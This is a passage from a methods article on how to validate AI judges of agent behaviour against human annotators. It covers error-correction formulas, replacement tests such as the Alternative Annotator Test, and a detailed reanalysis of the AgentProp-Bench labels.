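For agents, the two groups could be ordinary runs and runs on tasks that tempt the agent to break a rule. The annotators would need to spot violations equally well in both groups, and so would the judge. That assumption fails if the provoked violations are more blatant. The method also requires the annotators' errors to be independent of the judge's. Walter and Irwig cite work by Vacek showing that positively correlated errors generally make both tests look more accurate than they are.

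A simpler version, which Hui and Walter credit to Greenberg and Jekel, treats the standard test as correct but estimates the new test's false positive rate only in the low-prevalence group and its false negative rate only in the high-prevalence group. For the Tine test, the estimates were 1.7% and 3.4%, close to the full model's results. An agent study could similarly measure a judge's false alarms on a set of runs where violations are almost impossible, and its misses on a set where nearly every run contains one.

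### Correcting for known human error rates

If researchers know how often their annotators are wrong, they can correct the judge's figures directly. Choi, Kuai and colleagues (2026), in *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy*, give the correction for judges that mark answers right or wrong. For violations, let s be the annotators' sensitivity and f their false positive rate, which is 1 minus their specificity. Let A be the share of trajectories that both the judge and the annotators flag, and B the share that only the judge flags. Then

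A = s × T + f × F

B = (1 − s) × T + (1 − f) × F

T is the share of trajectories that are violations the judge flagged, and F is the share that are false alarms by the judge. The four coefficients form a 2 × 2 matrix, and inverting it gives

T = [(1 − f)A − fB] / (s − f)

F = [sB − (1 − s)A] / (s − f)

The prevalence is (h − f) / (s − f), where h is the share of trajectories that the annotators flag. Dividing T by the prevalence gives the judge's corrected sensitivity:

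sensitivity = [(1 − f)A − fB] / (h − f)

In the example with 5% prevalence, A is 0.045, B is 0.005, h is 0.064 and f is 0.02. The formula gives (0.0441 − 0.0001) / 0.044, or 100%, which is the judge's true sensitivity. The formula doesn't require the annotators' sensitivity, so to correct the judge's sensitivity, researchers only need to know how often annotators flag compliant trajectories.

It has to know that quite precisely, though. Estimating a specificity of 98% to within one percentage point takes about 750 trajectories known to be compliant, for instance because experts have checked them thoroughly. Choi and colleagues point out that collecting more ordinary labels can't remove this uncertainty.

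The correction also assumes that the judge's errors are independent of the annotators' errors. If the judge and the annotators miss the same fifth of violations and raise no false alarms, f is zero and the formula returns the uncorrected 100%.

### When the error rates are unknown

According to Choi and colleagues, one noisy label per item is generally not enough to determine accuracy when nobody knows how reliable the labels are. Researchers can still do a sensitivity analysis, which means repeating the calculation under several plausible assumptions and reporting the range of results. For the perfect judge in the example:

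| Assumed human specificity | Judge's corrected sensitivity |
|---|---|
| 100% | 70% |
| 99% | 82% |
| 98% | 100% |
| 97% | 128% |

The last value is impossible, so in a large sample it would rule out a human specificity as low as 97%, provided the errors are independent. In the other rows, a change of one percentage point in human specificity moves the estimate by 12 to 18 points. Labels like these can't establish the judge's sensitivity to within ten points.

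Violations that both the annotators and the judge miss need a separate calculation, because they inflate the judge's measured sensitivity. Suppose the annotators found 40 violations and the judge caught 36 of them, for a measured sensitivity of 90%. If both missed another five, the true sensitivity is 36/45, or 80%. Researchers who need a sensitivity of at least 80% can ask whether more than five shared misses are plausible, given how many trajectories they labelled and how subtle the violations are.

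A study can also allow for any amount of overlap between the judge's errors and the annotator's. If measured agreement is 86% and the annotator is 90% accurate, the judge's true accuracy lies between 76% and 96%. It is 96% if the two are never wrong together, because the annotator's errors then explain 10 of the 14 points of disagreement. It is 76% if the judge repeats all the annotator's errors and also causes all 14 points of disagreement. Egami and Shin describe a more general method by Chen, Rambachan and Tamer, which calculates such bounds for panels of models from outside information on their accuracy. The ranges may be too wide to be of much use, but they rely only on information the study has.

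### Corrected rates inherit the annotators' errors

Many papers validate a judge in order to report how often agents misbehave, and some use the human labels to correct the judge's rate. One such correction is the Rogan–Gladen formula, which Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen published in 1978 for disease screening. *The Rogan-Gladen estimator for outcome misclassification* gives it as

corrected rate = (flagged rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

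A judge with a true sensitivity of 80% and a true specificity of 95% flags 8.75% of trajectories when prevalence is 5%. The formula then gives (0.0875 − 0.05) / 0.75 = 5%, which is the correct prevalence.

A real study would have to measure the judge's sensitivity and specificity against human labels. With the annotator from the earlier example and independent errors, it would find a sensitivity of 57.7% and a specificity of 94.6%. The formula then gives 6.4%, the same share of trajectories that the annotator would flag. Whenever the labelled sample represents the full set, the correction turns the judge's rate into the annotators' rate, including their mistakes. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) applies this correction to judges and states in a footnote that it treats human evaluation as the ground truth. The calibrated rates in *AgentProp-Bench*, a benchmark with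 labels from one annotator, need the same caution.

The correction can also need more human labels than it saves. Choi and colleagues had eight models check one another's answers to multiple-choice questions. Only 6 of the 56 pairings would have needed fewer human labels to calibrate the judge than to check a random sample of answers directly. On a second benchmark, which included images, none would have. These comparisons used the benchmarks' answer keys, so they don't account for human mistakes.

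Prediction-powered inference, a newer approach, in its basic form takes the judge's average verdict over a large unlabelled set and adds the average of label minus verdict in a small labelled set. If the judge's flag rate in the labelled set is 13 percentage points higher than the annotators', the method subtracts 13 points from its rate in the unlabelled set. *Industrializing Prediction-Powered Inference* (Martinon, Merad and Raki, 2026) presents GLIDE, a software library that implements several versions of the method.

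The researchers tested GLIDE on R-Judge, a benchmark of 568 conversations between users and agents that experts labelled for whether the agent's behaviour posed a security risk. The experts marked 52.5% of the conversations as risky, and the judge, Claude Sonnet 4.6, marked 65.5%. GLIDE's *Case Study* reports a κ of 0.57 between the judge and the experts. The researchers hid all but 100 of the expert labels, estimated the rate of risky conversations, and repeated this 1,000 times.

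With the 100 labels alone, the 90% intervals were 16.4 percentage points wide on average. The best GLIDE method drew labels separately from each of five application areas. It narrowed the intervals to 13.1 points, about the width expected from 157 labels without the judge. The intervals contained the target rate about as often as they should, despite the judge's 13-point bias.

However, that target was the average of the experts' own 568 labels. The test shows that the method corrects the judge's errors, but the test can't detect the experts' errors. If the experts had missed 10% of the risky conversations and wrongly marked 2% of the safe ones, the true rate would be (0.525 − 0.02) / 0.88, or 57.4%. An interval of about 6.6 points on either side of 52.5% would still include 57.4%. With ten times as many labels and conversations, the margin would shrink to about 2 points, and the interval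 would usually exclude 57.4%. Martinon and colleagues leave disagreement between annotators to future work.

The labelling procedure can have a large effect. *"You" Is Not Toxic* (2026) uses human labels to correct a model's labels of online comments. It measures contagion between comments as a risk ratio, which would be near 1.63 with one rater per reference label and 2.39 with all the available raters. The correction works as intended in both cases, but the two sets of labels define different quantities.

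Chew and Williams add a second layer of correction to keep human error from carrying over. People label a random sample of the items, and an expert adjudicates a random part of that sample. The method uses the expert's decisions to correct the human labels, then uses the corrected labels to correct the automated ones. In their simulations, this reduced the typical error by 10 to 17% compared with using the adjudicated labels alone, as long as the ordinary labels contained useful information.

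The expert must also review some items on which the first annotators agreed. Suppose two annotators label 1,000 trajectories and disagree on 100. The expert reviews all 100, plus a random 90 of the 900 on which they agreed, and overturns 3 of those 90. The 90 are a tenth of the 900, so the annotators probably made the same mistake on about 30 trajectories. An expert who reviewed only the disagreements would have found none of these. Chew and Williams describe their target as the label the adjudication procedure would assign, so the expert's own mistakes still affect the result.

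## Testing whether a judge matches human annotators

Researchers running validation studies rarely know how often their annotators are wrong. Most instead conclude that a judge can stand in for an annotator if it agrees with people about as well as people agree with one another. But they often calculate the two agreement figures differently, and sometimes use different items for each.

### Human–human agreement is not an upper limit

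A judge can agree with human annotators more often than they agree with one another. In the earlier example, annotators who were each right 90% of the time agreed with one another on only 82% of trajectories. A perfect judge would match each annotator on 90% of trajectories and would match their majority vote more often than that.

Sun, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *The Collaboration Tax*, gave two language-model agents half of a puzzle each and had them solve it by exchanging messages. A judge labelled each conversation for the presence of each of four behaviours. Four experts then labelled 100 conversations without seeing the judge's labels.

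| Behaviour | κ among experts | κ, judge and expert majority | κ expected for one more expert |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every claim has a source in the puzzle | 0.398 | 0.707 | 0.52 |
| An agent asks its partner for a specific fact | 0.650 | 0.668 | 0.76 |
| The agents combine their information before deciding | 0.694 | 0.725 | 0.80 |
| The receiving agent reworks the answer | 0.567 | 0.508 | 0.69 |

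The judge's κ is higher than the experts' on three of the four behaviours. On the first, Sun and colleagues attribute the judge's higher κ to the majority vote smoothing out differences in how strict each expert was.

The last column is a rough check on that explanation. Suppose half of the conversations show the behaviour, the experts are equally accurate and their errors are independent. If κ between two experts is κₕ, another expert of the same accuracy would agree with the majority with a κ of about (3κₕ − κₕ²) / 2. (This assumes that a coin flip settles two–two splits.)

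By that standard, the judge does better than an expert on the first behaviour and worse on the other three. With 100 conversations, each κ is uncertain by roughly 0.15 either way, so the second and third gaps may be chance. The majority vote explains a rise from 0.40 to 0.52 on the first behaviour. The rest may be because the judge is more accurate than a single expert, or because the judge and most of the experts overlooked the same invented facts.

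Comparing the judge with one person at a time avoids the advantage of the majority vote. Han, Titericz and colleagues (2025), in *Judge's Verdict*, did this for 54 models that scored 1,994 answers against a reference answer. Three trained annotators scored every answer as wrong, partly right or right, and the average κ between them was 0.801. The researchers first dropped models whose scores had a correlation below 0.80 with the annotators' average. They didn't stop at correlation because a judge that marks every answer 0.3 points too low can still correlate almost perfectly with people. For the 36 remaining models, they calculated

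z = (judge's average κ with the annotators − average κ between annotators) / standard deviation of the annotators' κ values

Han and colleagues call a model "human-like" if z is between −1 and 1, and "super-consistent" if z is above 1. They found 23 human-like models and 4 super-consistent ones, whose highest κ was 0.813. They suggest that super-consistency could reflect either greater reliability or oversimplified judgments. κ alone is not enough to tell which, but an accurate judge would be expected to score above the human average.

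The cut-off is harder to justify. Three annotators form only three pairs, so the standard deviation comes from three κ values. It measures how much those pairs differ, and labelling more answers doesn't shrink it towards zero. One careless annotator would widen the range and let weaker judges count as human-like. The published z-scores are also hard to reproduce. GPT-4.1 has a κ of 0.792, below the human average of 0.801, but its z-score is +0.41. The paper explains that the human average shifts with the model under test, but its formula for that average includes only pairs of humans.

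### Equal κ with different mistakes

Even a like-for-like comparison can fail to reveal a weak judge, because people and judges may make mistakes on different items. Alnasser, Çetinkaya and colleagues (2026), in *How AI Models Manage Epistemic Authority*, studied what chatbots do when a user disputes their answer. One of their labels records whether the chatbot maintained its claim, modified it, abandoned it or replaced it with another. One expert labelled 320 replies, and a second independently labelled 100 of them.

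The judge agreed with the first expert on 70.9% of the 320 replies (κ = 0.52). The two experts agreed on 69% of the 100 replies they both labelled (κ = 0.54). Alnasser and colleagues conclude that much of the difficulty lies in the fine distinctions between categories, which people also find hard. But on the 69 replies where both experts chose the same category, which should have been the easiest in the sample, the judge matched them on only 31 (44.9%).

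The two κ values also come from different sets of replies. Even if the judge had sided with the first expert on all 31 disputed replies, it would have matched that expert on only 62 of the 100 shared ones, so it must have matched at least 165 of the other 220 (75%). The shared replies therefore seem to have been harder for the judge, and on those replies it agreed with the first expert less often than the second expert did. Studies should calculate both κ values on the same replies.

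Most of the problem disappears when "maintained" and "modified" are merged into one category and "abandoned" and "replaced" into another. The judge then matches 85.2% of the labels on which the experts agree. Its verdicts can support a claim about how often chatbots drop their answers, but are much weaker evidence of how often they soften them.

*Beyond Correlation* (Elangovan, Xu et al., 2024) recommends reporting a judge's results separately for items on which people agree and those on which they don't. In MNLI, one of the paper's data sets, five people decide whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. The judge's label is the most common answer from 20 runs of Claude 3 Sonnet. The table uses Krippendorff's α, which corrects for chance agreement as κ does but works with any number of raters.

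| How the five people voted | Share of items | α between people | α, judge and majority |
|---|---|---|---|
| All items | 100% | 0.70 | 0.72 |
| Five to zero | 58% | 1.00 | 0.83 |
| Four to one | 25% | 0.39 | 0.66 |
| Less agreement | 16% | 0.04 | 0.37 |

The judge does much worse than people on the unanimous items. It looks slightly better overall only because of the items that people dispute. Elangovan and colleagues show that even random labels can appear to beat human–human agreement in this way, because any label matches one of two people who disagree on a yes-or-no question.

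However, the 1.00 in the second row exaggerates the gap, because the researchers selected those items for perfect human agreement. A fairer test leaves one person out, keeps the items on which the other four agree, and compares how often the fifth person and the judge match them. Estimated from the published figures, the fifth person would match the other four on about 92% of these items on MNLI, and the judge would match them on about 88%. On SNLI, a similar data set, the figures would be about 91% and 80%. The judge is worse than a person on both, but the gap on MNLI is about 4 percentage points, compared with 11 in the original comparison.

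### The Alternative Annotator Test

Calderon, Reichart and Dror (2025), in *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge*, use the same idea of leaving one person out to decide whether a judge can replace an annotator. Applied to trajectories, the test works as follows:

1. Leave out annotator A. For each trajectory, count how many of the remaining annotators gave the same label as the judge, and how many gave the same label as A.
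2. Give the judge a point if its count is at least as high as A's, and give A a point if A's count is at least as high as the judge's. Both get a point for a tie. Divide each total by the number of trajectories to get ρ(judge) and ρ(A).
3. Choose a margin ε that allows for the judge being cheaper than a person. Use a one-sided paired t-test to check whether ρ(judge) is significantly greater than ρ(A) − ε.
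4. Repeat this for every annotator, and correct the results for having run several tests.
5. Calculate the winning rate, which is the share of annotators for whom the corrected result is significant. The judge passes if the winning rate is at least 0.5.

Suppose three annotators give yes-or-no labels to 100 trajectories. The judge and A tie whenever they give the same label, and also whenever B and C disagree. Only two kinds of trajectory separate them. In 9 trajectories, the three annotators agree and the judge doesn't. In 6, the judge agrees with B and C, and A is the odd one out. Then ρ(judge) is 0.91, ρ(A) is 0.94, and the standard deviation of the difference in points is about 0.39, so

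t = (0.94 − 0.91 − ε) / (0.39 / √100)

With ε = 0.2, t is about −4.4, and the judge clearly wins against A. With ε = 0.1, t is −1.8, which is no longer significant after correcting for three tests. If B and C give similar results, the judge passes with the larger margin and fails with the smaller one.

Calderon and colleagues use a margin of 0.2 when the annotators are experts, 0.15 when they are trained non-experts and 0.1 when they are crowd workers, because experts cost more. Researchers should choose the margin before they see the labels.

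The test needs at least three annotators and usually 50 to 100 items, with 30 as the minimum for the t-test. A margin of 0.1 often requires 100 to 150 items. Ma and colleagues' design would be suitable because three people labelled the same 100 trajectories, but Im's would not because it had only two annotators.

Studies should run the test separately for each label they report. On a data set of skin images, every model that Calderon and colleagues tried passed the test for questions about colour, but the models struggled with questions about shape. A judge of agents could similarly pass the test for task success and fail it for policy compliance.

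Some studies have only one expert, such as a Linux kernel developer. In the single-expert variant, the judge and several non-experts label the same items as the expert, and the test compares how well each matches the expert. This takes much less of the expert's time than labelling the whole data set, but any mistakes the expert makes count as correct labels.

Calderon and colleagues warn that researchers could make a judge pass either version of the test by comparing it with weak annotators. For example, if half of the trajectories contain a violation and three annotators are each right only 70% of the time, with independent errors, the κ between them would be about 0.16. In a typical sample of 100 such trajectories, a coin flip would pass the main test with a margin of 0.2 but fail with a margin of 0.1. Calderon and colleagues ask researchers always to report human–human agreement and, when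 agreement is low, to use a margin below 0.1 and more items. They also recommend publishing the individual labels and describing who the annotators were.

Rare behaviour creates a similar loophole even when the annotators are perfect. If 5 of 100 trajectories contain a violation, a program that never flags anything loses to each annotator on those 5 and ties on the other 95. With a margin of 0.1, t is about −2.3 for every annotator, which is significant after correction, so the program passes with a winning rate of 1. Calderon and colleagues propose an adaptation for imbalanced labels. A study of rare misbehaviour should use it or report the judge's sensitivity next to the test result.

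### A test without shared annotators

The Alternative Annotator Test requires the same people to label all the items, which is often impractical when a single trajectory takes an hour to read. *ALTRA-TEST* (Omar, Dror and colleagues, 2026) presents a version that needs at least three human labels per item but doesn't require a record of who gave them. It could use only the trajectories in Wang and colleagues' phone-agent data that have three or more labels.

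The test checks whether a group of annotators becomes less consistent when the judge replaces one of its members:

1. Draw a random sample of the items, allowing repeats, until it is as large as the original set.
2. For each item drawn, pick three of its human labels at random and calculate α for the whole sample.
3. Replace one of the three labels on each item with the judge's label, and calculate α again.
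4. Subtract the first α from the second, and add a margin of 0.1 × (1 − human α).
5. Repeat this several hundred times. The judge passes if the result is above zero in at least about 95% of the repetitions.

If α between people is 0.6, the margin is 0.04, so the mixed group's α has to stay above about 0.56. The program that never flags anything would fail this test. With perfect annotators and 5 violations in 100 trajectories, the margin is zero because the annotators never disagree, but replacing one label in three with "no violation" reduces α from 1 to about 0.48.

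In simulations with known answers, 88% of judges more accurate than the annotators passed with 100 items, and 98% passed with 200. Fewer than 5% of judges less accurate than the annotators passed. These simulations used four possible labels, and Omar and colleagues note that yes-or-no labels require more items. A study that labels whether or not agents broke a policy should therefore use more than 100 trajectories.

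Omar and colleagues also tested the method on real labels with known answers. CIFAR-10H contains many people's labels for small photographs of animals and vehicles, and the original data set provides the correct labels. The average person was right 94% of the time. The researchers ran 45 combinations of model and prompt on these photographs.

| Accuracy compared with the average person | Combinations | Passed |
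|---|---|---|
| At least as high | 9 | 8 |
| Lower | 36 | 0 |

This is better evidence than most replacement tests have, because the correct answers don't come from the annotators whose agreement the test measures. But the 45 combinations involve only ten models, so they are not 45 independent trials. People also agree unusually well on these photographs (α = 0.88), which leaves a margin of only about 0.01. At an agreement of 0.3, about the level on Im's policy labels, the margin would be 0.07. The test therefore becomes more lenient as labels become less reliable, and this check doesn't cover unreliable labels.

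Omar and colleagues recommend using the test only when human agreement is at least 0.2. In their simulations, random labels began to pass when agreement fell below 0.1. Even with good agreement, the test can't detect mistakes that the judge and the annotators share. Neither can the Alternative Annotator Test, in which the ideal judge always gives the annotators' majority label.

The result also depends heavily on the task. With one standard prompt, models passed in 71 of 201 combinations of model and data set. When each model could use the best of up to five prompts, the number rose to 95. Some of that increase may come from having several chances to pass, so researchers who try several prompts should choose one using separate items before running the test.

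### When disagreement is information

Both tests assume that the annotators are looking for the same answer. One objection is that subjective questions have no single right answer, so disagreement reflects real differences of opinion, which a majority vote discards. Elangovan and colleagues give the example of a text's readability, on which people can reasonably differ. They expect much less variation on whether one sentence follows from another.

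The objection doesn't apply to most questions about agent behaviour, because they concern what happened. In one of Sun and colleagues' conversations, an agent listed walls that weren't on its map because it had swapped the rows and columns. An expert who decided that every claim in that conversation had a source would have missed the error. An expert could likewise be wrong about whether an agent cancelled a booking or edited an unrelated file.

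Disagreement can also come from an unclear rule, such as the airline's policy on upgrades. Such disagreement is worth reporting because it reveals a gap in the policy, but it doesn't mean a good judge should pass half of the affected trajectories.

The objection is strongest when a study measures how people feel about an agent's behaviour. Some users want an agent to rebook a cancelled flight without asking, and others would consider that presumptuous. If 40% of annotators object, a majority label of "acceptable" hides a disagreement the developer needs to know about. The study should report the 40% and check whether the judge predicts such splits. For ratings of this kind, Elangovan and colleagues propose binned Jensen–Shannon divergence, which compares the spread of the judge's ratings with that of people's.

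Omar and colleagues offer two variants of their test. One also fails a judge that makes the labels too consistent, since this would hide real differences of opinion. The other runs the test separately within groups of annotators. They tried the second variant on a data set about the safety of chatbot conversations, whose annotators belonged to 13 overlapping groups defined by age, education, gender and race. Four models passed when the researchers pooled all the annotators, but only one passed in every group. The other three failed among Latinx annotators. These models may have judged safety differently from those annotators, but a judge can also fail a test like this because a group provides too few labels for a clear result.

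To find out which kind of disagreement they have, researchers can ask annotators to relabel the disputed trajectories a few weeks later, without seeing their earlier answers, and to cite the step that decided each label. Elangovan and colleagues point out that random errors tend not to recur. An annotator who reads the rule differently will usually give the same answer again and cite the same step. One who missed the violation the first time may find it, or may repeat the label but be unable to cite a step that supports it.

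## What one annotator's labels can support: AgentProp-Bench

All of these checks need labels from more than one person, and many studies have very few such labels. The first version of *AgentProp-Bench* relied almost entirely on one annotator. It is a useful worked example because its author published the full table of labels and verdicts, and later collected more labels.

*Evaluating Tool-Using Language Agents* (Gurram, April 2026) introduced AgentProp-Bench to study how one mistake spreads through an agent's run. Before the agent's first tool call runs, the test software replaces one argument with a wrong but valid one. For example, a request for the weather in London might become one for Manchester. Gurram then measures how often the agent's final answer is wrong. Nine models produced 1,350 runs of this kind on calendar, weather and medical tasks with simulated tools.

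Gurram's judge, called the ensemble, takes the majority vote of three models (GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash), each of which compares the agent's final answer with a reference answer. Gurram compares the ensemble with substring matching, a common shortcut that looks for shared text. To check both methods, Gurram labelled 100 final answers as correct or incorrect, 10 to 12 from each agent model. A second person independently labelled seven of them and agreed with Gurram on six.

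### Six matches out of seven

Matching on six of seven answers is 86% agreement, but the 95% confidence interval runs from about 42% to 99.6%. Two people who agree only 60% of the time would match on at least six of seven answers about one time in six.

If both people were equally accurate and made independent errors, 86% agreement would mean that each was right 92% of the time. The best guess from so little data is that about eight of Gurram's 100 labels were wrong. Seven shared answers are too few to check whether one annotator had too much influence on the reference labels, which Ma and colleagues could do because they had three annotators label every trajectory.

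Gurram's task was easier than most because it required only comparing a final answer with a reference, not reading the whole run. But Gurram and the judges could have disagreed without either making a mistake, because their instructions differed. Gurram's criterion allowed minor differences in wording and extra explanation, while the judges' prompt mentions only wording. An answer that gives the right meeting time and then adds three sentences of advice might pass with Gurram and fail with a judge.

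The paper identifies the annotator as the first author in its account of the labelling, and as "a domain expert" in the caption to the main results table. Both may be true, but anyone who reads only the table would probably assume that an outside specialist supplied the labels.

### Rebuilding the κ

| | Annotator: correct | Annotator: incorrect | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ensemble: correct | 19 | 6 | 25 |
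| Ensemble: incorrect | 19 | 56 | 75 |
| Total | 38 | 62 | 100 |

The ensemble and the annotator both accept 19 answers and both reject 56, so they agree on 75 of 100. Chance agreement is 0.25 × 0.38 + 0.75 × 0.62 = 0.56, so κ = (0.75 − 0.56) / (1 − 0.56) = 0.432, which matches the published value. A program that rejected every answer would have agreed with the annotator on 62.

The ensemble rejected 56 of the 62 answers that the annotator labelled incorrect (90%), but accepted only 19 of the 38 labelled correct (50%).

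*Evaluating Tool-Using Language Agents* (2026) gives two different 95% intervals for this κ, 0.239 to 0.622 in the results and about 0.28 to 0.58 in the limitations. The usual approximation gives 0.24 to 0.62, so the wider interval is correct. The narrower one is close to a 90% interval, and neither accounts for errors in the labels.

### Changing ten labels

Ten wrong labels is a reasonable number to test because it is slightly more than the eight estimated above. The effect on κ depends on which ten labels are wrong.

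| Correction to the labels | Agreement | κ | Correct answers minus answers the ensemble accepts |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 75% | 0.43 | 13 |
| Ten of the 19 answers that only the annotator accepted are incorrect | 85% | 0.62 | 3 |
| Ten of the 56 answers that both rejected are correct | 65% | 0.29 | 23 |
| Ten of the 19 answers that both accepted are incorrect | 65% | 0.10 | 3 |
| Five answers that only the annotator accepted are incorrect, and five that both rejected are correct | 75% | 0.43 | 13 |

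Gurram uses a common verbal scale for κ, on which 0.43 counts as "moderate". If ten of the labels were different, the same verdicts could count as "substantial", "fair" or "slight". In the last row, ten labels change but every number in the table of counts stays the same, so a stable κ doesn't show that the labels are right.

Ten independent mistakes would be unlikely to all fall in one cell. If the annotator were 90% accurate and made errors independently of the ensemble, κ against perfect labels would be about 0.56 instead of 0.43. But the annotator and the judges worked from the same reference answers, and any mistakes they shared would have raised the published κ.

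### The "conservative bias"

The ensemble accepted 25% of the answers and the annotator accepted 38%. Gurram calls this a conservative bias and concludes that the ensemble underestimates the true rate of correct answers by about 13 percentage points.

Sampling error alone leaves this figure uncertain by about nine points either way. The evidence that the ensemble is stricter than the annotator also depends on few labels. The ensemble was stricter in 19 cases and more lenient in six, a split that chance would rarely produce. But if a second reader agreed with the ensemble that three of those 19 answers were incorrect, the difference would no longer be significant at the 5% level. It would disappear completely if the reader judged 13 of them incorrect.

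The labels show that the ensemble is stricter than Gurram. The ensemble may also be too strict in general, but Gurram could equally be too lenient, and the difference in instructions could explain part of the gap.

### Correcting the propagation rate

In 158 of the 1,350 runs, the wrong argument had a visible effect, such as an error message or a different tool result. The ensemble rejected the final answer in 123 of these, or 78%. Gurram then corrected that rate with the human labels. The annotator had rejected 56 of the 75 answers that the ensemble rejected, and 6 of the 25 that it accepted, so the corrected rate should be

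0.778 × 56/75 + 0.222 × 6/25 = 0.63

Gurram reports about 0.62. The discrepancy is small, and the same formula reproduces both ends of the published range across models, 0.46 and 0.73. Label errors could change the rate much more. The corrected rate would be 0.74 if ten of the 19 answers that only the annotator accepted were incorrect, and 0.53 if ten of the 56 that both rejected were correct. Even with perfect labels, the small sample leaves a margin of about nine points.

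The 100 labelled answers also probably include only about a dozen from runs with a visible effect, since only 12% of the 1,350 runs had one. The correction assumes that the ensemble's verdicts are equally trustworthy whether or not a run had a visible effect.

Applying the correction to individual models is harder to defend. With these labels, the formula amounts to

corrected rate = 0.24 + 0.51 × ensemble's rate

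A model whose answers the ensemble always accepted would get a corrected error rate of 24%, and one whose answers it always rejected would get 75%. The correction therefore halves every difference between models. The ensemble's error rates range from 43% to 97% across models, while the corrected rates range only from 46% to 73%. The formula would be right if the same share of rejected answers were actually correct for every model, but a model that usually answers correctly will probably have a larger share of correct answers among its rejected ones.

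The Rogan–Gladen formula instead assumes that the judge's sensitivity and specificity are the same for every model. It gives 0.69 for all models together, but −0.18 for DeepSeek-V3 and 1.17 for GPT-4.1-nano, both impossible. These two models had only 14 and 35 runs with a visible effect, so chance may partly explain the impossible values.

The judge may also make different errors on different agents. *Frozen Judges, Moving Agents* (2026) reports that a fixed judge's error rates can change when the agents change. On the coding benchmark SWE-bench, the paper's judges ranked agents fairly well, but in 8 of 33 comparisons where the reference results were inconclusive, a judge reported a significant improvement. Gurram would have needed far more than 10 to 12 labels per model to correct each model's rate separately.

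Even with better labels, 0.62 would not measure how often the injected error causes a wrong answer. By the ensemble's verdicts, GPT-4o-mini answered only 24.4% of tasks correctly with unaltered tool calls and 16.2% with the wrong argument injected, so it would have failed most of these tasks anyway. Measuring the error's effect requires running the same tasks with and without it.

### Keeping the ensemble

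Gurram reports how well each judge agreed with the annotator and, on a larger set of runs, with the majority of the three models.

| Judge | κ with the models' majority | κ with the annotator | 95% interval for κ with the annotator |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 0.770 | 0.567 | 0.39 to 0.74 |
| Ensemble | – | 0.432 | 0.24 to 0.62 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.821 | 0.379 | 0.19 to 0.55 |
| GPT-4o | 0.792 | 0.336 | 0.14 to 0.53 |
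| Substring matching | 0.143 | 0.049 | −0.12 to 0.22 |

GPT-4o-mini agreed most with the annotator, though it agreed least of the three models with their majority label. (The text gives a range of 0.30 to 0.44 for the three models, which doesn't match the table.) Ranking the judges by agreement with other models would have put GPT-4o-mini last.

Gurram kept the ensemble because a majority vote can correct one model's quirks and because the two intervals overlap. The second reason is weak because both judges assessed the same 100 answers, so they should be compared on the answers where their verdicts differ. Two judges can differ clearly on those answers even when their intervals overlap. The first reason holds if the models make different mistakes, but GPT-4o and Gemini outvote GPT-4o-mini whenever they both make the same mistake.

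Switching to GPT-4o-mini would not clearly have been better. Its score is the highest of several on one small sample, so the score would probably be lower on a new one, and the model may simply apply a standard close to Gurram's for how much extra explanation is acceptable. All three judges are also among the nine agents under test, and with about a dozen labelled answers per agent, Gurram could not check whether a judge favoured its own answers. Keeping the ensemble is therefore defensible, but the labels don't show that it was the best choice.

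### Which claims the April labels support

| Claim in the first version | Support from the labels |
|---|---|
| The ensemble is much better than substring matching | Survives a plausible number of label errors |
| The ensemble is too strict | Holds relative to this annotator |
| A visible error leads to a wrong answer about 62% of the time | Holds relative to this annotator, within wide margins, and does not measure the error's effect |
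| Models' ability to reject errors is independent of their ability to recover from them | Not supported |
| A monitoring program cuts GPT-4o-mini's hallucinations by 23 points | Not supported |
| The ensemble is a validated judge | Not supported |

The most secure result is that the ensemble agreed with the annotator more often than substring matching did. The ensemble agreed on 75% of the answers, while substring matching agreed on only about half, judging by its κ. Reversing one label on which the two methods differ changes this gap by two answers, so about a dozen labels would have to be wrong, all in the ensemble's favour, to close it. Random mistakes are unlikely to produce that pattern.

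The result is also believable because substring matching accepts any answer that contains a word of more than three letters from the reference. If the reference is "the meeting starts at 10:00", then "I could not find the meeting" passes. However, Gurram overstates the result by calling the method worse than a coin flip, because the interval for its κ includes zero. The same uncertainty makes the claim that the ensemble is eight times closer to human annotation meaningless.

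There is too little data to support the abstract's claim that rejection and recovery are independent abilities, whoever labels the answers. The claim relies on a correlation of 0.126 across nine models, and some models' recovery rates come from very few runs (two, for Gemini 2.0 Flash). In the limitations, Gurram acknowledges that only a strong correlation would have been detectable, and describes the result more cautiously as no evidence of correlation.

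The monitoring program detects signs of trouble, such as tool errors, and can make the agent decline to answer. GPT-4o-mini's hallucination rate was 55.8% without it and 32.8% with it. Gurram measured both rates by substring matching and had no human labels for either. The argument for comparing them is that any bias affects both equally, which requires substring matching to make the same errors in both conditions. It may not, because the monitor replaces some answers with refusals and so changes the text being matched.

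Comparing the ensemble with human labels was the right thing to do, but the ensemble did poorly. It accepted only half of the answers that the annotator accepted, and Gurram acknowledges that its κ is below the 0.60 needed for "substantial" agreement. Calling the later results "validated" suggests that the judge passed a test, but the study only measured how far it differed from one person's labels.

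Gurram deserves credit for making these problems easy to find. The first version states that Gurram was the annotator, gives the size and result of the seven-answer overlap, and includes the full table of counts. Gurram also released the labels, runs and code, and explained an earlier coding mistake that had forced one propagation rate to be exactly 1.00.

### What more annotators changed

For the second version, two people labelled all 100 answers without seeing each other's labels or any automatic verdict. They agreed on 92%, with a κ of 0.835. The rates used to correct the ensemble stayed the same, so Gurram's own labels probably did too. If they did, the published κ fits only one split of the eight disagreements, in which the second person accepted seven answers that Gurram had rejected and rejected one that Gurram had accepted.

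The second person's labels strengthen the claim about the ensemble's bias. That person accepted 44 answers, compared with Gurram's 38 and the ensemble's 25, so the ensemble was stricter than both people. The two people used the same written criterion and had similar backgrounds, though, and an outsider might have been stricter than either.

The new labels weaken the case for using the ensemble in place of a human annotator. Its κ with the second annotator must lie between 0.30 and 0.60, wherever the eight disputed answers fall in the table of counts. In April, a reader could still have blamed the ensemble's low κ on a difficult labelling task, but the two annotators agreed with each other much better than the ensemble agreed with either of them.

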